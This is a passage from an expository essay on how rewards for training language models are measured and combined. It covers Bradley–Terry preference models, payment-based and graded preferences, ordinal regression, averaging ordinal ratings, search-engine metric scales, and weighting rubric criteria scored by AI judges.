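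Including the penalty in the reward before the division is worse. Suppose all eight answers to a prompt are right, and the program gives each a reward of 1 minus β times its drift. The rewards differ only because of drift, and their standard deviation is proportional to β. Dividing by it cancels β, apart from the effect of ε, so a designer who lowers β from 0.1 to 0.0001 to make the penalty negligible gets the same advantages on that prompt. Yao and colleagues therefore compute the advantages from the checker's rewards alone and apply the drift penalty afterwards.

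## Learning rewards from human comparisons

Adding rewards across prompts requires measuring them all in the same unit, but a person who picks the better of two responses to a prompt only ranks them. To infer how much better one response is, developers add an assumption about how often people pick the worse one.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model in 1952. It sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ on prompt x at

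P = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If their rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance, rising to 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 98 per cent for a difference of 4. Training a reward model means searching for rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

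Solving the formula for the gap gives

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = log(P/(1 − P)),

which is the logarithm of the odds. Suppose two reward functions r and r′ imply the same probabilities. Their gaps are then equal for every pair of responses to x, so r′ − r must be the same for both responses in any pair. It can depend only on the prompt, which means that r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + b(x). In the other direction, any b(x) cancels in the gap and changes no probability. A reward of 7 for a poem and 5 for a medical answer therefore doesn't make the poem better. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

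Multiplication is different. Doubling every reward would turn a 73 per cent chance into 88 per cent, so the model seems to have a fixed unit. That unit comes from people's errors. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the formula follows if each person perceives the value of a response plus a random error with a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, and picks the response that seems better. If v is the value and q is the size of the errors, then

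P = σ((v(x, y₁) − v(x, y₂))/q).

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model as the special case in which q is 1. Setting q to 1 makes the size of people's errors, whatever it is, the unit of reward, so the learned gap is the difference in value divided by people's actual q. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this fact to simulate careless labellers. Doubling q has the same effect as halving every difference in value, so accuracy on a pair that people judged correctly 90 per cent of the time drops to 75 per cent.

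Chess ratings have the same form in a different unit. A difference of 400 Elo points corresponds to odds of 10 to 1, so one unit of Bradley–Terry reward is about 174 Elo points. In *ELO-Rated Sequence Rewards*, Ju, Hei and colleagues (2024) used such ratings as rewards to train a program to play Atari games. Changing the constant that corresponds to the 400 affected how fast and how steadily the program learned Pong, but its games ended up about equally long whichever constant they used, as one would expect from a change of unit.

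The relative sizes of the gaps between rewards also depend on the assumed distribution of people's errors. If people choose correctly 90 per cent of the time on one pair of responses and 99 per cent on another, the second gap is 2.09 times the first under Bradley–Terry, but 1.82 times if the errors are normally distributed. Comparisons among three responses can test these assumptions. If people prefer a to b and b to c 90 per cent of the time each, they should prefer a to c 98.8 per cent of the time under Bradley–Terry and 99.5 per cent under the normal model. Distinguishing these rates would take hundreds of judgments of the same pair, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically contain one judgment per pair.

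When a pair of responses has been compared only once, no finite reward gap fits best, because a larger gap always makes the recorded choice more probable. Reward models still give finite gaps, partly because training stops and partly because one network scores every response. Because the network is shared, a pair's gap reflects how consistently people chose on other pairs that the network treats as similar.

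### When people make larger errors on some prompts

Suppose one prompt asks for a cover letter, and the worse response misspells the employer's name. Another prompt asks whether two medicines are safe together, and the worse response wrongly says yes. Avoiding the misspelling is worth 1, and answering the medical question correctly is worth 3. Nearly all the labellers notice the misspelling, but fewer of them notice the medical error because they are not pharmacists.

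| | Cover letter | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in value | 1 | 3 |
| Size of people's errors, q | 0.25 | 1.5 |
| Share who choose the better response | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Learned gap in reward | 4 | 2 |

The real gap in value between the better and worse responses is larger for the question about medicines (3) than for the letter (1), but the learned rewards reverse that order, with gaps of 2 and 4. Suppose an update makes the better answer about medicines 10 percentage points more likely and the better letter 6 points less likely. The update's real value is 0.10 × 3 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.24, but its value under the learned rewards is 0.10 × 2 − 0.06 × 4 = −0.04, so training discourages it.

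The drift penalty doesn't correct the mistake. With a penalty weight of 1 and a reference model that gives either response half the time, the best policy writes the better letter 98 per cent of the time and gives the better medical answer 88 per cent, matching the labellers' success rates. If the rewards were the real values, the figures would be 73 and 95 per cent.

For gaps in learned reward to be comparable across prompts, people's errors, measured in units of value, would have to be the same size on every prompt, so hard questions could produce no larger errors than easy ones. Careful and careless labellers would have to be spread evenly over the prompts, and split votes would have to come from error rather than from people wanting different things. Under these conditions the learned reward is v/q + b(x) with the same q for every prompt, which is the form that a sum over prompts requires.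 I see little reason to expect the first condition to hold, since checking a drug interaction takes more knowledge than spotting a typo.

More choices of the same kind, even from a million labellers, would still produce gaps of 4 and 2 and wouldn't reveal q. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) note in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* that multiplying both the values and the errors on one prompt by the same number leaves every choice probability unchanged.

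Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, avoid this problem with two fixed thresholds of quality. They also use labels for whether each response clears each threshold. Suppose a response clears the lower one in 84 per cent of judgments and the upper one in 50 per cent. If the errors are normally distributed, the response's value is at the upper threshold, and the standard deviation of the errors equals the distance between the two thresholds. The thresholds work like the freezing and boiling points of water on a thermometer, if they mark the same two levels on every prompt.

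In practice, Fang and colleagues took these labels from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at quantiles of their scores. The unit is therefore a distance on another model's scale. If that model also learned from comparisons, its unit may vary between prompts for the same reason.

### Why comparisons can't settle trade-offs

The problem extends beyond Bradley–Terry. Whitfill and Slocum consider any algorithm that receives comparisons between responses to the same prompt and then picks a model from a given set. They prove that no such algorithm picks a most preferred model for every set of models and every preference, however many comparisons it receives.

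The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Model L writes the better letter and gives the worse medical answer, and model M does the reverse. One developer values the better letter at 1 and the better medical answer at 3, and so prefers M. A second developer values the better letter at 3 and the better medical answer at 1, and so prefers L. When comparing the answers to each prompt, both developers choose the letter without the misspelling and the correct medical answer. The algorithm therefore receives the same data from both and has to pick the same model, which is wrong for one of them.

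The theorem covers every possible set of models, including those where a trade-off is unavoidable. If one of the available models gives the best response to every prompt, comparisons are enough to find it.

The proof also assumes that people choose without error. A defender of Bradley–Terry could reply that the two developers would make mistakes at different rates, which would reveal their values. Whitfill and Slocum answer that people will choose correctly almost every time both when a response corrects an obvious spelling mistake and when it corrects dangerous health advice. Under Bradley–Terry, equal rates of choice would then imply equal gaps in value. This seems to me a decisive objection to inferring importance from the rates alone.

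Their other evidence is weaker. They collected numerical judgments of how much better one response was than another, and found that the distribution of these judgments had a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. But the Bradley–Terry model only requires the errors on a single pair to be logistic. Differences in value can vary from pair to pair in any way, so a histogram over thousands of different pairs doesn't test the model directly.

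"Ordinal data" has a narrow meaning in the theorem. A developer who says "I prefer M to L" also gives only an order, yet that one answer settles the example. Enough comparisons between whole models, or between gambles over them, would determine all the relative sizes, just as the traveller's choices between a train and a standby ticket did. The usual data include no comparisons of an improvement on one prompt with an improvement on another.

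*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes a similar-sounding proposal, which is to ask people to compare responses to two different prompts. It argues that such pairs differ more in quality on average, so people label them more accurately. That may be true, but these questions compare levels, not improvements. A developer's preferences between models never determine whether a good letter is better than a good medical answer, because adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards leaves those preferences unchanged. The labeller would have to use some other standard, such as how good each response is for its kind.

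### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers to read a prompt with two responses, choose the better one, and enter the most money they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgments on conversations from Anthropic's published preference data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Whitfill and Slocum reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing the better response.

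One labeller put the value of getting a proper list of data structures instead of just a spreadsheet error message at 6.34, and the value of getting a fuller, more formal explanation of "nuclear family" at 0.13. A program can then fit rewards so that r(x, y′) − r(x, y) is as close as possible to the payment for moving from y to y′. If there is enough data and the payments track value exactly, the sum of these rewards ranks all models correctly.

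The experiments used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot without a separate reward model. DPO adjusts the chatbot to make the preferred response more probable, relative to a reference model, than the rejected one. A response's implied reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the chatbot and its probability under the reference model. Whitfill and Slocum's version fits the differences between these rewards to the payments.

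In their first experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to judge which model was better overall. Each method chose a blend of the two, and Whitfill and Slocum counted the choice as right if the blend leaned towards the model that the labeller preferred. Payments led to the right choice in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, and comparisons alone in 83.29 per cent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where payments were right 91.67 per cent of the time and comparisons 33.33 per cent. (The two figures add up to more than 100 because either choice was right if the labeller was indifferent.)

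This is the best evidence for the method because it tests the rewards against preferences between models, but the test is small. Someone who has just priced three improvements may judge the models by adding up the prices. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot before expanding the one that looked promising.

They also checked whether the amounts contain anything beyond the order. On held-out pairs, training on payments predicted payments with 55.92 per cent lower squared error than training on comparisons. If the amounts had been random numbers attached to an order, training on them should not have reduced the error like this. The result shows that the amounts are predictable, but people's pricing habits could also explain that.

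In a simulation where a reward model replaced the labellers, training on the exact reward gaps gave a 50 per cent higher mean reward than training on only their signs. The simulated gaps contained no error, so this is an estimate of the benefit of perfect measurements.

The last experiment trained a chatbot with 7 billion parameters on the real payments. The table gives the share of held-out pairs on which each version favoured the response people preferred.

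| Pairs | Comparisons only | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| All, with equal weight | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| All, weighted by importance as rated by another chatbot | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Those that differ mainly in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Those that differ mainly in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The version trained on payments did better on substance and much worse on style. A method that gives up small improvements to get large ones should behave like this if people pay little for style. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with GPT-4's, the version trained on payments won 5.9 per cent of comparisons, and the other version won 3.8 per cent.

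Most of these figures are close to what a coin toss would give, and they depend heavily on β. The table uses a β of 0.1. At 0.01 the payment-weighted scores were 75.6 against 47.2 per cent, and at 0.25 they were 28.2 against 22.8. Using payments scored higher at all three settings, but the experiment provides little evidence of how large the advantage is.

### What the payments measure

The labellers didn't have to pay the prices they stated, so they may have exaggerated, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis in which hypothetical and real payments were not very different. Exaggeration would be harmless if everyone exaggerated by the same factor on every prompt, but not if people doubled their figures for medical safety, where a high price looks responsible, and gave honest figures for poems.

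Whitfill and Slocum interpret the preference between models, which the rewards should represent, as the developer's. But the labellers, who earned about 15 dollars an hour, said what they themselves would spend.

The theorem that payments identify the best model assumes that utility is linear in money, meaning the tenth dollar matters as much as the first. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026), which uses payments to measure how strongly people prefer one option, warns that such measures depend on the curvature of utility when people pay in money. Suppose a labeller imagines having 100 dollars to spend, and their utility of money is its natural logarithm. They would pay up to 66.71 dollars for an improvement worth 1.1 units of utility, since log 100 − log 33.29 = 1.1, and up to 39.35 dollars for an improvement worth 0.5. The payments for two of the smaller improvements add up to 78.70 dollars,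 more than the payment for the larger one, although their combined utility is only 1.0. The error is negligible when payments are tiny compared with the person's budget, so a designer can reduce it by keeping the stakes small.

Whitfill and Slocum then divided each labeller's payments by that labeller's standard deviation to put all five people on one scale. They justify this with their uniqueness theorem, but the theorem only allows multiplying the rewards on all prompts by the same constant. A single person labelled each pair in the training data, so the division multiplies rewards on different prompts by five different constants.

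Suppose one labeller's payments have a standard deviation of 5 dollars and another's of 50 cents. The first offers 6 dollars for the right dose of a medicine, and the second offers 1 dollar for a charming poem. Dividing each payment by its labeller's standard deviation gives 1.2 and 2, so the poem counts for more. That would be correct if the second labeller tended to offer less imaginary money for the same difference in value, but not if they had received a batch of pairs in which little was at stake.

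Assigning pairs to labellers at random would make the second explanation unlikely. Division would then be a sensible way to estimate the conversion rates between the five labellers' scales, if they were all reporting the same preference. If they care to different degrees about what chatbots say, dividing imposes an equal spread on their concerns. That is a comparison between people, which no theorem about one developer's preferences supports. The training data can't show which is the case, because no two labellers rated the same pair. On a small separate set of pairs rated by more than one labeller, their agreement was roughly 67 per cent.

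A named reference improvement would be a better common unit than a standard deviation. Whitfill and Slocum also tried this. They set the value of one improvement at 1, asked for the values of all others relative to it, and included both kinds of answer in the final dataset. If everyone used the same reference, such as correcting a wrong dose, differences in how freely people spend imaginary money would cancel out. But people could still differ in how much the reference improvement matters to them.

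### Graded preferences

Many datasets already record how strong a preference is. In the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, labels run from −3 to 3, depending on which response is better and by how much. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it easier to call a preference strong or weak than to rate its strength with a number.

Developers have mostly turned these grades into numbers by hand. For Llama 2, for example, Meta tried raising the required reward gap by 3, 2, 1 or 0, from the strongest grade to the weakest. The grades are ordinal, so 5, 2, 1 and 0 would represent them just as well, but the trained rewards would differ.

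*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) estimates the spacing between grades from the data using ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. In its model, a labeller perceives the gap in reward plus a logistic error, and the grade depends on which thresholds this perceived gap falls between. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5 for "slightly better", 1.5 for "better" and 3 for "significantly better", with the same values below zero for grades favouring the other response. If the true gap is 2, the labeller chooses "significantly better" 27 per cent of the time, "better" 35 per cent, "slightly better" 20 per cent, "about equal" 11 per cent, and a grade favouring the wrong response 8 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards and thresholds together to make the recorded grades as probable as possible.

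If all labellers use the same thresholds on every prompt, and their errors are the same size everywhere, the learned thresholds are gaps in reward measured on a ratio scale. A gap of zero means that two responses are equally good, and only the unit is arbitrary, so one can say that "significantly better" takes a gap six times as large as "slightly better". The rewards have a separate zero for each prompt but share a unit, which is needed to sum them over prompts.

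Grades can even reveal differences in the size of errors, which plain choices can't. Suppose that "significantly better" means a difference in value of at least 2 on both the letter prompt and the medicines prompt.

| | Cover letter | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| Share who prefer the better response | 98.2% | 88.1% |
| Share who call it significantly better | 1.8% | 66.1% |
| Log odds of the two shares | 4 and −4 | 2 and 0.67 |
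| Distance between them | 8 | 1.33 |

The distance in the last row is the threshold divided by the size of the errors, so the error size is 2/8 = 0.25 for the letter and 2/1.33 = 1.5 for the medicines. Multiplying the first log odds by these sizes recovers the real differences, 1 for the letter and 3 for the medicines. Khorasani and colleagues give a general model of this kind, with shared thresholds and a separate error size for each prompt.

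Afsharrad and colleagues fix the error size at 1 for every prompt, so the distance must also be the same for every prompt. A developer with many judgments per pair could check whether it is. But a good fit wouldn't prove that the gaps are right. Suppose people say "significantly better" when they feel sure, so that the threshold is two error sizes instead of two units of value. Then 88 per cent give the letter the top grade and 50 per cent give it to the medical answer. The distance is 2 on both prompts, so the model fits perfectly but returns the reversed gaps of 4 and 2.

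The evidence so far doesn't settle which of these things people do. Khorasani and colleagues took pairs from HelpSteer3 on which all labellers but one agreed about the direction, and checked whether the remaining labeller agreed too. That labeller agreed in 96.35 per cent of pairs where the others had given weak grades and in 100 per cent where they had given strong ones. Khorasani and colleagues note that one would see this result whether strong grades marked larger differences in value or differences that were large compared with people's errors.

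Most existing data can't separate the two by other means either. Khorasani and colleagues prove that if grades stand for known margins in units of reward, one can work out the error size on a prompt only when the margins don't add up. For example, if a beats b by 1 and b beats c by 1, one can work out the error size if a beats c by 3, but not if a beats c by 2. This also requires knowing the underlying comparison scores, not just the labels. The margins failed to add up for 12 of the 22,756 prompts in their HelpSteer3 training data and for none of the 6,765 in HelpSteer2.

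They therefore use one network for all prompts to estimate the error size from features of the prompt. A chatbot trained this way beat one trained by ordinary DPO on 65.3 per cent of 800 test prompts, as scored by a separate reward model. When they held the error size constant, the figure was 56.6 per cent. Adjusting for the prompt evidently helped, but they don't claim that the fitted sizes match those of people's real errors.

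For ordinal regression, Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if some rewards and thresholds put every training example in its correct interval, multiplying them all by a number above 1 always improves the fit, so training would enlarge them forever. They prevent this by penalizing large thresholds. The weight of that penalty also helps set the unit, so a developer who changes the weight must also change β.

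On one benchmark, their ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for a plain Bradley–Terry model. This comparison is sound because the counts don't depend on the unit of reward. They also report that the average reward gap on wrongly ranked pairs fell from 3.827 to 0.501, which they call an 87 per cent reduction in severity. But the penalty shrinks all the ordinal model's rewards, for correctly and wrongly ranked pairs alike, so some of that reduction may be a change of unit. Dividing each model's average gap on wrongly ranked pairs by its average gap on correctly ranked pairs would remove this doubt.

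Their main version had the best overall score in seven of twelve combinations of base model, training data and benchmark. These benchmarks test only whether a model ranks responses to the same prompt correctly, so they give no evidence about a common unit. Predicting the grades is a closer test. On 448 held-out pairs, the ordinal model came within one grade of the label 72.5 per cent of the time. The best of the older methods, with thresholds fitted after training, did so 48.7 per cent of the time.

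Grades also have a ceiling, whereas a labeller who names a price can always name a higher one. The top grade, "significantly better", applies both to correcting a rude reply and to correcting a fatal dose. Once nearly all labellers give a pair the top grade, the only remaining evidence of how much better one response is than the other is how few of them chose a lower grade.

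## Averaging ratings and weighting several criteria

People can also grade each response on its own. Suppose two reviewers grade medical answers from 1 to 4, and they give one answer 3 and 3 and another 1 and 4. The first answer has a mean of 3 and the second has a mean of 2.5. If the grades record only an order, a programmer may store the top grade as 10 instead of 4. The means are then 3 and 5.5, so the second answer has the higher mean, although neither reviewer has changed their mind.

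### Which comparisons of means survive relabelling

Let g₁, g₂ and g₃ be the gaps between neighbouring labels, and let S₁, S₂ and S₃ be the shares of ratings above the first, second and third grades. Every rating is worth at least the lowest label, and each higher grade that it reaches adds one gap, so

mean = lowest label + g₁S₁ + g₂S₂ + g₃S₃.

If one option's shares of ratings above the three cut-offs exceed another's by d₁, d₂ and d₃, its mean is higher by g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + g₃d₃. On an ordinal scale, the gaps g₁, g₂ and g₃ can be any positive numbers. If none of the d's is negative and at least one is positive, the first option has the higher mean under every labelling. If one of them is negative, making the matching gap large enough gives the other option the higher mean. So one option has the higher mean under every increasing relabelling exactly when its share of ratings is at least as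 large above every cut-off and larger above at least one. Statisticians call this relation first-order stochastic dominance.

Suppose reviewers grade many answers from two versions of a medical chatbot.

| Grade | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 2% | 5% |
| Wrong but harmless | 18% | 10% |
| Correct but confusing | 50% | 30% |
| Correct and clear | 30% | 55% |

With labels from 1 to 4, B has the higher mean, 3.35 against 3.08. But neither version dominates, because 98 per cent of A's answers are better than dangerous and only 95 per cent of B's are. If g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the gaps between successive labels, starting from the lowest, B has the higher mean only when 0.05g₂ + 0.25g₃ is greater than 0.03g₁. If the upper two gaps are equal, A has the higher mean once the gap between dangerous and the next label is more than ten times as large as either of them.

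A designer choosing between A and B therefore only needs to judge whether the first step is worth more or less than ten of the others. An optimiser still needs the exact labels, because other pairs of versions have different thresholds.

The median avoids the problem, because relabelling never changes which rating is in the middle. The median is "correct but confusing" for A and "correct and clear" for B. But a designer who maximised the median would be indifferent to almost half of the ratings. If 45 per cent of B's answers were dangerous instead of 5 per cent, its median would still be "correct and clear".

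### The dispute over averaging ordinal data

Based on his classification of scales, Stevens allowed medians and percentiles for ordinal data, but means and standard deviations only for interval scales and above. Researchers who follow this rule can't use common significance tests that compare means, such as the t-test, on ordinal grades.

The psychometrician Frederic Lord mocked the rule in 1953 with a story about numbers on football shirts. A team suspects that someone has tampered with the vending machine that hands out the numbers so that the team gets low ones. A statistician checks by averaging the numbers, and defends the calculation on the grounds that "the numbers don't remember where they came from". Later defenders of this view separated statistics from measurement. A t-test requires assumptions about how the data were sampled and distributed, but its derivation doesn't depend on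 what the numbers represent.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, trace the argument through the following decades. The psychologists James Townsend and Gregory Ashby gave cases where ignoring the scale type makes a test's result misleading. Scholten and Borsboom found a flaw in Lord's story itself. The statistician is asking about bias in the machine that hands out the shirt numbers, and the players' numbers are only a sample of its output. Those numbers give an interval scale for the machine's bias, so averaging them is consistent with Stevens's rule.

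Helen Marcus-Roberts and Fred Roberts took a middle position. They argued that whether a statistical test is appropriate depends only on the population and the sampling, but that researchers should test only meaningful hypotheses if they want a conclusion about the population that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale.

With enough ratings, a t-test would show beyond reasonable doubt that chatbot B's mean label is higher than chatbot A's. If the programmer changed the labels to 1, 20, 21 and 22, a t-test on the same ratings would show that A's is higher. Both tests are statistically valid, but neither shows which chatbot is better. In their textbook, Jeff Sauro and James Lewis agree with Lord but warn researchers not to call one effect on an ordinal scale twice as large as another. That warning is too weak, because even the direction of an effect can depend on the labels.

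Marcus-Roberts and Roberts seem to have the better of the argument, especially where someone will train a system on the mean.

### Rescaling the measures of search engines

Researchers who evaluate search engines have tested how much the spacing of scores affects their conclusions. They usually score the list of results for each query and average the scores over the queries. One popular measure is reciprocal rank, 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result. Suppose engine A puts its first relevant result first for one query and fourth for another, while engine B puts it second both times. A's mean reciprocal rank is 0.625 and B's is 0.5, so A seems better. If we average the positions instead, A's mean is 2.5 and B's is 2, so B seems better.

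Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr argue that reciprocal rank and most other popular measures are not interval scales, because their possible values are unevenly spaced. To repair a measure, they list every possible pattern of relevant and irrelevant results, order the patterns by score from lowest to highest, and replace each distinct score with its place in that order. For example, discounted cumulative gain has 12 distinct values for lists of four results. The top three values, 3.131, 2.631 and 2.5, become 12, 11 and 10, so steps of 0.5 and 0.131 both become 1.

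They tried this on three collections from the Text Retrieval Conference, each with 50 queries and between 72 and 129 search systems. The order of the average scores changed, and so did about 25 per cent of the decisions about which systems differ significantly. Some differences stopped being significant, and others became significant.

In *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (Moffat, 2022), Alistair Moffat objected to evening out the spaces between scores. He treats a list of results as a category, to which the measure assigns a number for its usefulness to some group of users. Usefulness is a ratio-scale quantity, and the available lists need not be evenly spaced along it, just as a university's salary points can be unevenly spaced amounts of money. Evening out the spaces distorts the original scores if they do represent usefulness, and is unlikely to help if they don't.

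*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2022) maintains that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale. It cites the solvability axiom, which requires that for any two unequal differences there are objects that mark off the smaller one inside the larger. It also criticizes Moffat for using "meaningful" in its everyday sense. *An Intrinsic Framework of Information Retrieval Evaluation Measures* (2023) agrees about equal spacing and classifies measures using information contained in the measures themselves.

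Moffat is right about the spacing. Solvability is a structural condition, so a scale can exist without it. The traveller's utilities of 0, 0.7 and 1 are unevenly spaced, but they belong to an interval scale because choices between gambles determined their spacing.

But Moffat's argument requires evidence that a measure represents usefulness. With reciprocal rank, moving the first relevant result from second place to first adds 0.5 to the score, as much as having it in second place instead of nowhere. Some users may value the two changes equally, but finding out requires asking them. The rescaled measures have the same weakness, since no one asked users whether neighbouring patterns are equally far apart in usefulness. Ferrante and colleagues say they never meant the rescaling to make a measure more defensible as a measurement of usefulness. The 25 per cent figure is best read as an estimate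 of how often the conclusions depend on a spacing that nobody has justified.

They also found that the choice of units can change how engines rank after averaging. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the engine retrieves. If all lists have the same length, both are proportional to the number of relevant documents found for a query, so they rank engines identically on every query. But their averages over the 50 queries of one collection ranked the engines differently, with a correlation of 0.86 instead of 1.

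This happens because recall divides by the total number of relevant documents, which varies by query. Suppose one query has two relevant documents and another has ten, and each engine returns ten results per query.

| | Found for first query | Found for second query | Mean precision | Mean recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine A | 2 of 2 | 4 of 10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Engine B | 1 of 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

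Precision gives every relevant document equal weight, while recall gives a document found for the first query five times the weight of one found for the second. Ferrante and colleagues compare recall to weighing objects on planets with different gravity and averaging the weights. One could defend either measure, but only with a view about how much a document is worth to the searcher.

### Weights as exchange rates

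The same difficulty arises when a designer combines scores on several criteria into a weighted sum. Suppose a judge scores answers for accuracy from 0 to 100 and for clarity from 0 to 10, and the designer sets the weights at 0.7 and 0.3. One answer scores 80 for accuracy and 4 for clarity, and another scores 76 and 9. The totals are 57.2 and 55.9, so the first answer ranks higher. If a colleague rescales the clarity scores to run from 0 to 100 and keeps the weights, the totals become 68 and 80.2, and the second answer ranks higher.

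A weight is an exchange rate between units, like the warehouse robot's five minutes per broken item. At these weights, one point of accuracy makes up for 2.33 points of clarity. That rate stayed the same when the colleague moved clarity to a finer scale, so clarity became ten times as important. To prevent this, the colleague should also have cut the weight on clarity from 0.3 to 0.03.

Saying that accuracy matters more than clarity, or that it counts for 70 per cent, therefore doesn't determine the weights. A designer can find them by asking how large an improvement on one criterion would make up for a particular loss on the other, as with the client who traded translation errors against waiting time. If raising clarity from 4 to 9 exactly makes up for losing 4 points of accuracy, one point of clarity is worth 0.8 points of accuracy, assuming that each criterion's points are equally valuable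 throughout that range. The zeros of the two scales don't matter as long as the judge scores every answer on both criteria.

### Equal weights in rubric-based rewards

For tasks without a single correct answer, developers increasingly use rubrics written for each prompt, with criteria such as "gives the maximum daily dose" or "tells the user when to see a doctor". A language model scores every answer on each criterion, and the program usually averages the scores with equal weights, which seems neutral.

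In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that equal weights gave the criteria unequal influence. Their judge answers "Yes" or "No" to whether an answer satisfies a criterion, and its score is log P(Yes) − log P(No). They define a criterion's gain Δ as the judge's average score for answers that satisfy the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't. In a weighted sum, satisfying the criterion adds, on average, its weight times its gain. A judge that is more confident about doses than about tone will give the dose a larger gain. With Mistral-7B as judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so at equal weights a criterion one standard deviation above the average counted about 2.5 times as much as one a standard deviation below it.

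The rewards ordered answers less accurately when Fan and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, which is to rescale each criterion so that answers score 0 on average if they fail it and 1 if they satisfy it. They rescaled using true labels for which answers satisfied which criteria, then measured how often the rewards put a whole group of answers in the right order, with answers that satisfied more criteria always scoring higher. On a dataset called PointRubric, this share fell from 75.30 to 70.26 per cent with one judge and from 84.89 to 79.14 per cent with a stronger one, Qwen3.6-27B. On a second dataset, it fell from 14.87 to 12.39 per cent with the first judge and from 36.99 to 21.95 per cent with the second.

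To explain the drop, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two answers into three parts. The first, B, is the difference that would remain if every criterion had the average gain and the judge made no errors. The second, G, comes from differences among the gains, and the third, E, comes from the judge's errors. Suppose a rubric has three criteria with gains of 2, 2 and 8, which average 4. One answer satisfies the first two criteria, and another satisfies only the third. Then B = 4 × (2 − 1)/3 = 1.33 in favour of the first answer. But G = [(2 − 4) + (2 − 4) − (8 − 4)]/3 = −2.67, so even if the judge makes no errors, the second answer gets 1.33 more reward than the first, although it is worse.

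If the better answer is the one that satisfies the criteria with large gains, G is positive and unequal gains help. On PointRubric, the original scores ranked 99.00 per cent of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86.44 per cent when it was negative.

Rescaling makes G zero, but it also divides each criterion's errors by that criterion's gain. Suppose a vague criterion has a gain of 2 and a clear one has a gain of 20, and the judge's errors on both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3. When one answer satisfies only the clear criterion and the other satisfies neither, the sum of the raw scores puts them in the wrong order less than once in 2,000 comparisons. After rescaling, each criterion has a gain of 1, but the errors on the vague criterion have a standard deviation of 1.5, and the order is wrong 32 per cent of the time. When one answer satisfies only the vague criterion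 and the other satisfies neither, rescaling lowers the error rate only from 37 to 32 per cent.

Defining the target, which here is the number of satisfied criteria, requires a common unit. Estimating that number from noisy scores is a separate problem, in which unreliable scores should count for less. In the example, if half of all answers satisfy each criterion, the best linear estimate multiplies the vague criterion's score by 0.050 and the clear one's by 0.046. Weighting the raw scores equally comes close to this, whereas the rescaling multiplies them by 0.5 and 0.05 respectively.

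Part of the measured drop may come from leaving some scores undivided. Fan and colleagues estimated the gains separately in each group of answers, and they left a criterion's raw scores unchanged if all the answers in the group satisfied it or none did. Such a criterion can't affect the correct order, so any differences in its scores are errors. The program added these errors at full size to the other criteria's scores, which it had divided by about 22 on average. When they converted the raw scores to probabilities before dividing, PointRubric accuracy with the first judge fell by 2.88 points instead of 5.04. The gains for probabilities are about 0.7, so skipping the division matters much less. Enlarged noise therefore probably does reduce accuracy, but by less than the main reported figures.

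Weights chosen to reflect importance did no better. PointRubric's official weights are 3 for hard requirements and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues compared them with equal weights in ten settings, taking the official total as the correct ranking. Although this favored the official weights, they lowered accuracy in four settings, by less than one point each, and made no difference in two. A weight of 3 triples a criterion's influence regardless of its gain, so the criteria do not influence the total in the proportions the benchmark's designers chose.

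### Repairs proposed in 2026

Fan and colleagues' own remedy is to cap the scores. For each group of answers, their program splits all the judge's scores into a low cluster and a high cluster and takes the median of each. It then moves any score outside the interval between the medians to the nearer end. No criterion can then contribute more than the width of the interval, and scores within the interval keep their differences. Capping ranked 77.22 per cent of PointRubric groups correctly with the first judge and 85.37 per cent with the second, slightly more than the raw scores did. The gain in training was larger. A model trained on the capped scores reached 52.24 on a writing benchmark, against 45.83 with raw scores and 43.32 before training, averaged over three runs for each method.

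Calibration converts scores by comparing them with an outside target. Suppose experts accept 70 per cent of the answers that one judge scores at 8, and 90 per cent of those that another judge scores at 8. Replacing each score with the matching acceptance rate puts both judges on one scale. Its unit is not arbitrary, because the scale is a probability. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, recommend learning this conversion from held-out data before adding several judges' scores. They warn that replacing scores with ranks does not justify adding them, and the same problem affects the evenly spaced search measures.

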